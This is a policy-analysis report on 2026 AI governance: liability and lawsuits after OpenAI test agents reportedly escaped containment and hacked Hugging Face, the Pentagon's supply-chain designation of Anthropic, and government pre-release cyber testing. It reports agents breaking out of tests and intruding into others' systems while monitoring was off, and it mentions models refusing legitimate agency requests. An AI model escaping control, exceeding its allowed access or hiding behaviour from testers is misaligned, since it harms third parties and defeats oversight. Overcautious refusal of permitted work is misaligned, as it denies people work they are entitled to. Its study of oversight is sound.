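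People can also wrongly blame AI for disruptions. In November, disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration led to speculation about rogue AI, which the homeland security secretary encouraged by repeating an unnamed contact's theory. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

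### What legislators and state officials did

The first official demands came on 4 August, when fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI. They asked it to preserve records and to stop all tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

On 10 August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI (29 signatures) and Anthropic (22 signatures) asking how the agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Reuters had reported that monitoring was switched off during some earlier OpenAI tests.

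On 15 September, ten House members from both parties sent a letter urging House leaders to move quickly on AI legislation. They objected to "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", as quoted by MeriTalk. If California's figures are right, the gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents justifies their complaint. They proposed robust monitoring and independent oversight, and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. The day before, President Trump had said that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China.

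On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He wanted developers to give independent researchers the same access employees have throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed legally requiring companies to disclose their incident logs to third parties and reveal how much computing power they devote to controlling AI.

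The senators disagreed over whether the country could risk stricter rules. Joni Ernst, a Republican, thought that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. His doubt is reasonable for agents inside China, but Beijing might not object as strongly if Chinese agents got into systems abroad.

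The hearing took place 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for Congress, but it imposed no duties on any developer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an inquiry. Litigation looks more likely to produce an order that binds a company soon.

### Liability when nobody intended the intrusion

Prosecutors could have charged a person who broke into Hugging Face, but it is harder to charge anyone when an agent does it, because computer-crime statutes traditionally require proof of what a human intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for such statutes. The agents' recorded reasoning does not solve this problem, because a model is not a defendant and the agents' aims were not OpenAI's.

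Negligence is an easier fit because it does not require intent. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. One traditional American test compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

As a hypothetical example, suppose halting ExploitGym in June would have cost OpenAI $100,000, while continuing carried a 10 percent chance of a break-in that would cost others $5 million. The expected loss from continuing is $500,000, so a careful company would have halted the test if that would have removed the risk.

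Before May, OpenAI could have argued that an escape was too unlikely to plan for. That argument became much weaker once its staff had seen agents on the internet in May and traced an alarm to ExploitGym in June. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A court might still find the damage hard to value, or hold that Hugging Face's own security flaws contributed to it.

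Strict liability would go further by making the developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable precautions can launch as many agents as it likes and leave others to bear the remaining risk. Strict liability would also give it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, but some of those tests help developers find out what a model can do before they release it.

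Ohm proposed strict liability for serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused any of these, so the proposal would not have helped Hugging Face. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy plan a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. Ohm expected years of confusing case law if Congress left the courts to adapt the existing statutes.

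Some of that litigation has begun. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. LASST is asking for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI acknowledges the breach was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

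California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. Attorney General Rob Bonta based the case on the state's rules against public nuisance and unfair competition. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safe its products were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet tested these claims.

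The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

which is less than one day of OpenAI's search through its records. A court could arrive at a much larger number by counting every misleading statement or every affected consumer separately. Otherwise, the injunction that California also seeks would matter far more than the fine, because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

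OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that other laboratories have identified the problem, but the claim is weaker as a defence. American courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, because an entire industry can be careless.

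OpenAI also stresses that the agents' actions were unintended and that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. The second claim is relevant to the safety of its commercial products. But OpenAI chose to test without those safeguards, so a plaintiff could use the same claim to argue that the rest of the containment should have been stronger. Selena Deckelmann, who leads technology at the Wikimedia Foundation, argues that OpenAI admits its agents are unpredictable and must also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the risks.

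Hugging Face has not taken that position publicly. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Liability depends partly on victims being willing to sue, and companies that do business with a large AI developer may prefer not to.

Liability may also discourage disclosure. California built its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not searching old records is safer. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, especially if the penalty for concealing an incident exceeded the likely cost of admitting it.

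## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic and the rules for buying AI

A government that buys an AI system can set conditions before the system does any harm. It can withhold payment until the system passes its tests, forbid the supplier from training other models on government data, and require the access it needs to monitor the system. It can also restrict what its own staff do with the system and make sure it can switch to another supplier.

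In the most prominent dispute of 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

### Rules for civilian agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.

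Most duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, ensure that people can intervene, offer remedies or appeals to those affected, and consider feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

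An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, but the officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI inside the agency.

The memorandum would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Yet Robodebt was used to decide what people owed the state, which seems to be exactly the kind of use the memorandum is for.

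M-25-22 turns some of these aims into contract terms for purchases made since the autumn of 2025. A supplier may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent. Contracts should let the agency keep testing the product, require notice before the supplier adds new AI features, and make it practical for the agency to take its data elsewhere. Under a further memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, agencies must require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The rules therefore cover what a product may express as well as how safely it works.

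Agencies can apply these rules only to systems they know they have. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported using or planning to use AI had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of it. The current memoranda came later, so the inventories may have improved. But an agency that has not listed a system is unlikely to have tested it properly.

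### Rules for weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the 2023 text, their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

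Senior officials have to review a proposed autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, including human-supervised systems that protect a base against sudden attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description, so the kind of system that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 could go into service without these reviews.

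The Pentagon does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. Congress requires the department to notify it of changes to the directive, but the department decides what the directive contains.

The directive applies to weapons, and OMB's memoranda exclude national security systems, so neither covers most of what the Pentagon does with a language model. When an analyst uses Claude to sift through data about Americans, the limits come from surveillance law, the department's internal policies and the contract with the supplier.

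### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two uses at issue.

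The contract was a weak form of oversight even before the Pentagon objected to it, because those prohibitions were only promises by the customer. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and the monitoring built into the government version could not block anything. Claude's training might still have led it to refuse some requests, but Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or the press.

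In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department insisted that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every contract to buy AI services. Anthropic kept two of its restrictions and gave up the rest.

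Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued mainly that Congress had written the law before AI could combine and analyse so much information about so many people. He also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

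Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

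Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies, including the civilian housing finance regulator, began blocking Claude the same day.

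The formal designation is dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

Procurement power has been the fastest of the instruments so far. The government threatened Anthropic on a Tuesday and acted that Friday. By contrast, OpenAI had known about its agents' escapes for weeks before anyone in government could ask about them. But the Pentagon was acting on limits it had accepted since 2024, and no harm had prompted it to act.

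### The government's reasons

The government's central argument is that Anthropic has no authority to restrict lawful military operations, because voters elect the president, not the company, to command the armed forces within the law. A supplier that could forbid a lawful military use would hold what Hegseth called a "veto power" over operations. The problem would grow with every supplier that wrote its own rules, because a commander might then have to remember what each model was permitted to do.

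Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had taken the dispute to the press, and that one of its executives, talking to another Pentagon supplier during a military operation, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology. In a later court declaration, Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

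That last point is the most persuasive practical objection, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most, and no commander in that position can telephone a supplier. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only if it wanted to cross one of the two lines. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

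The claim about disabling Claude did not hold up in court. Anthropic testified that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

It fell back on a narrower worry, that a future version might contain a hidden change that the tests would miss. Lawfare's account of the summary judgment hearing summarised this as a fear of undisclosed guardrails that put the company's private morality ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. Guardrails can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange an exception. Testers also cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a trained model.

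But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. It had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence three days before calling it a danger. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. These actions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and finding software flaws is a different job from choosing targets. Michael's email is stronger evidence, because an official who believed that a company might sabotage weapons would not normally hurry to sign a contract with it.

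### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that foreign components left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

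| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with a system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
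| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a petition for rehearing pending |

Lin suspended the February orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she made the block permanent.

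Lin's free-speech ruling followed the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. It argued that refusing the contract terms would have been enough. Lin pointed out that the terms had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

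Lin's due process ruling rested on the government's failure to let Anthropic respond before publicly branding the company and shutting it out of federal work. She thought a response would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how deployed models work.

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to find in writing, before using it, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin noted in her order that nothing in the record shows which alternatives the Pentagon considered. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which she said the Pentagon was always free to do. The statute gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business.

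The government's lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They also said the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system. Companies that had read only the secretary's post would not have known this. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

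The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

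Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon in September. Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would also restrict functions the department needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority held that a supplier's motives are irrelevant under the 2018 act, which concerns what the supplier does.

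Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the act covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The disagreement over the statute is about the meaning of "manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". If a manufacturer programmed its drones to stay away from airports and told every customer so, the majority's reading would apparently let a department that wants to fly near an airport treat that feature as a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the manufacturer was necessary for national security, but courts rarely overrule such findings. Henderson's reading stays closer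 to the law's evident purpose, which is to catch interference that the buyer does not know about. The majority's reading also has some merit, since a hidden restriction could endanger soldiers even if its author meant well.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and different statutory definitions explain much, but not all, of the difference between the two rulings. Anthropic argued in both courts that the government was punishing it for speaking and had denied it a fair hearing. It won on both points in California and lost on both in Washington.

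For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other agencies can use Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

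### Who may limit a system the state buys

The dispute was about whether a supplier may refuse to sell for certain purposes, and what the state may do if the supplier refuses. Nobody involved seriously claimed that an AI company should direct military operations.

Robert Dees, a retired major general, makes the case for the state in *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026). He accepts that debates about autonomy, targeting and surveillance are legitimate, but wants elected officials and accountable military leaders to settle them rather than leaving them to private companies' usage policies. This is a strong argument against letting a supplier make the final decision, but a weaker one against letting a supplier withdraw, since the state remains free to buy from someone else or build its own.

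Anthropic's two limits should also be considered separately. Saying that Claude cannot safely control a weapon is like an engineer's warning about a bridge's maximum load. The builder usually knows the product's failures better than the buyer, so a sensible buyer would want the warning, although it could still test the product and reach its own conclusion. With surveillance, Claude might be capable of analysing Americans' data on a huge scale, and Anthropic's main objection was that the law should not allow it, a question on which the company has no special expertise.

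A contract that permits "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only as far as the law does. Much of the legal restraint on autonomous weapons comes from a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change, so such a contract lets it set some of its own limits. The surveillance statutes are older than the technology, and agencies can already buy some data about Americans that they would need a warrant to demand.

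According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two clauses would have restricted it little in practice, and it was objecting to them on principle. Anthropic still had a reason to want them, because a later secretary could have different intentions.

The public also cannot rely on a supplier's limits unless every capable rival imposes them too, and Hegseth said the rivals had not asked for them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal message as "safety theater". His company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

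Congress is better placed than the Pentagon or Anthropic to set limits on military uses of AI. A statute that restricted AI surveillance of Americans or required human control of certain weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also answer the complaint about unelected executives, because voters could remove the people who passed it. The disadvantage is that legislation takes time. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, but that would tell Congress what had gone wrong without settling which uses are acceptable. Until Congress decides, the limits will depend on bargaining power, and the designation greatly strengthened the Pentagon's position.

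The dispute may also affect what other companies tell the government. A company that sees a rival face exclusion for insisting on a restriction has a reason not to ask for one, or to keep quiet about a weakness in its product. Thirty-eight people working on AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. A buyer that depends on its suppliers to say what their systems cannot do would lose information as a result.

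### Competence against control

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers a theory of why governments struggle with suppliers like Anthropic. A state that relies on private experts wants them to be highly competent, but the most competent are the hardest to control. If it tightens control, it loses some of the independent expertise that made them worth hiring. Because the state cannot maximise both competence and control, no arrangement satisfies it for long, and it keeps making reforms.

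How much freedom the state gives private experts depends on two pressures. Rapid technological change makes the state more dependent on them, which favours giving them more freedom, while intense rivalry with other states makes it less willing to tolerate their independence. Combining these pressures gives four modes of control, which Johansen and Kruck match to periods of American policy on autonomous weapons.

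| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | State and companies build capacity together (1990s) | The state builds its own capacity (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | Voluntary guidelines, few binding rules (2000s to mid-2010s) | Strict rules, monitoring and sanctions for companies (early 2020s) |

They measure rivalry partly by military spending. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technological change by patents, computing power and official descriptions of breakthroughs. The history fits the theory reasonably well, but some of the dating is debatable. They class the later 2010s as a time of moderate change because AI patents levelled off, yet researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's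 language models, in 2017. They also discuss Directive 3000.09 under the state-building period, although the Pentagon first issued it in 2012.

Both pressures were strong in 2026, so the theory predicts strict rules backed by sanctions. The Pentagon's actions partly fit that prediction, since it made a contract term compulsory and punished the supplier that refused it. But the term removed restrictions, and the same administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. Johansen and Kruck define control as preventing private innovators from doing less than the state wants or developing technology in ways it does not want. By that definition the Pentagon was tightening control over Anthropic, but someone worried about what the Pentagon might do with Claude would say it was loosening control over the system. The theory does not deal separately with limits on the state itself.

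The theory's central prediction, that exerting control means losing expertise, has some support. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests it could not easily do without it. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors were having to re-engineer products they had built with Anthropic's help. Within weeks of the designation, other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos. The theory also predicts this kind of dissatisfaction after any attempt at control. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials have since argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

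How much expertise the Pentagon lost depends on the alternatives. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and the best model the Pentagon can still buy trails Claude by two months, the replacement would manage tasks about 71 percent as long. If another supplier offers a model as capable as Claude, the Pentagon loses almost nothing beyond the cost of switching. Competition between suppliers makes the trade-off less severe, which helps to explain why Hegseth could be harsh when a department with only one capable supplier would have had to negotiate.

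Competition does less to improve oversight. If each supplier knows that another will accept the Pentagon's terms, none can hold out for a safeguard, however good its technical reasons. The state gains control over its suppliers but may lose the advice of the one that best understands the danger.

Dees proposes that the government avoid the trade-off by developing or commissioning open models that it can inspect, modify and run without a supplier's permission. That would remove the risk of a company withdrawing its product. It would also have protected the Pentagon's supply from interruptions unrelated to a supplier's ethics, such as the one in June 2026, when the government's own export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline.

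The Pentagon tried something similar in the later 2010s, when it set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and put more research money into its own laboratories. Johansen and Kruck write that the results disappointed almost everyone, because the new bodies had unclear mandates and the department could not compete with private companies for talent. Building a frontier model would be harder still. A government could instead adapt an existing open-weight model at much lower cost, but by 2026 the most capable of those were Chinese.

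## Government testing of models before release

A government can use contracts to influence only the systems it buys. Pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before customers can use it, could in principle cover every frontier model. In the United States and Britain, however, national testing bodies can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

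### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that imposed what the law firm Linklaters called "testing and reporting requirements" on AI developers. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. The companies did not have to pass a test or wait for approval. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A president can impose or remove such a duty without waiting for Congress.

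The Commerce Department set up the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that its work stayed largely the same. It checks whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. No statute establishes CAISI, so its future depends on whichever administration is in office.

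UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by early 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024, which it later renegotiated. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do even if the commercial version would refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities and after release.

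### How Mythos Preview changed American policy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company promised not to release the model to the public, but let technology companies use it to find and fix such flaws through Project Glasswing, a programme described in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

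Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a model and then proposed adding another 70. The White House opposed the expansion, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The administration was already trying to influence who could use a private company's model, without a licensing law or a published procedure.

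In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the security risks. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new CAISI agreements a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation.

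A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The limit in the signed order was 30. The companies' worry about delay was reasonable. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 percent in 14 days, 19 percent in 30 and 67 percent in 90. A model held for 90 days could face much stronger competitors at launch.

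### What the June order provides

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section sets up the testing scheme.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold for those capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold, making them covered frontier models.

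A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government must meet requirements for confidentiality, security and the protection of intellectual property.

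The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* mistakenly describes them as a window before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases, so a developer could keep a model with its partners for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or launch it publicly soon after they receive it.

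The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the benchmark and the framework for voluntary access. It gave them 30 days for several defensive tasks, including setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

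The section's final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, or for one that releases a model after alarming test results. But the final clause limits only the powers the section creates. Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5.

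### Deadlines met in private

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmark is classified, so nobody outside the process can check whether it was ready too.

Officials reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The largest American developers are probably taking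 part, but the public does not know what they have promised.

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. Companies that officials did not invite cannot tell whether their next model would qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

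As far as is publicly known, the NSA has not named any covered frontier models, and no results from the scheme have appeared. CAISI has also published fewer of its own results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause either came later or did not cover all reports.

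CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), but it continues to work on evaluation methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what its user could do without it. The draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", for super intelligence, because the administration has told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

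### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI publishes much more, so its work best shows what a government can learn from testing. One of its main tests is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten attempts. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to completely take over the simulated network, which it calls a cyber range.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so its main advantage was that it sometimes completed the attack.

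OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the range as well. It succeeded in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in three of ten according to AISI's later figures. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six of ten. It was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which is based on industrial equipment, and did so in three of ten attempts.

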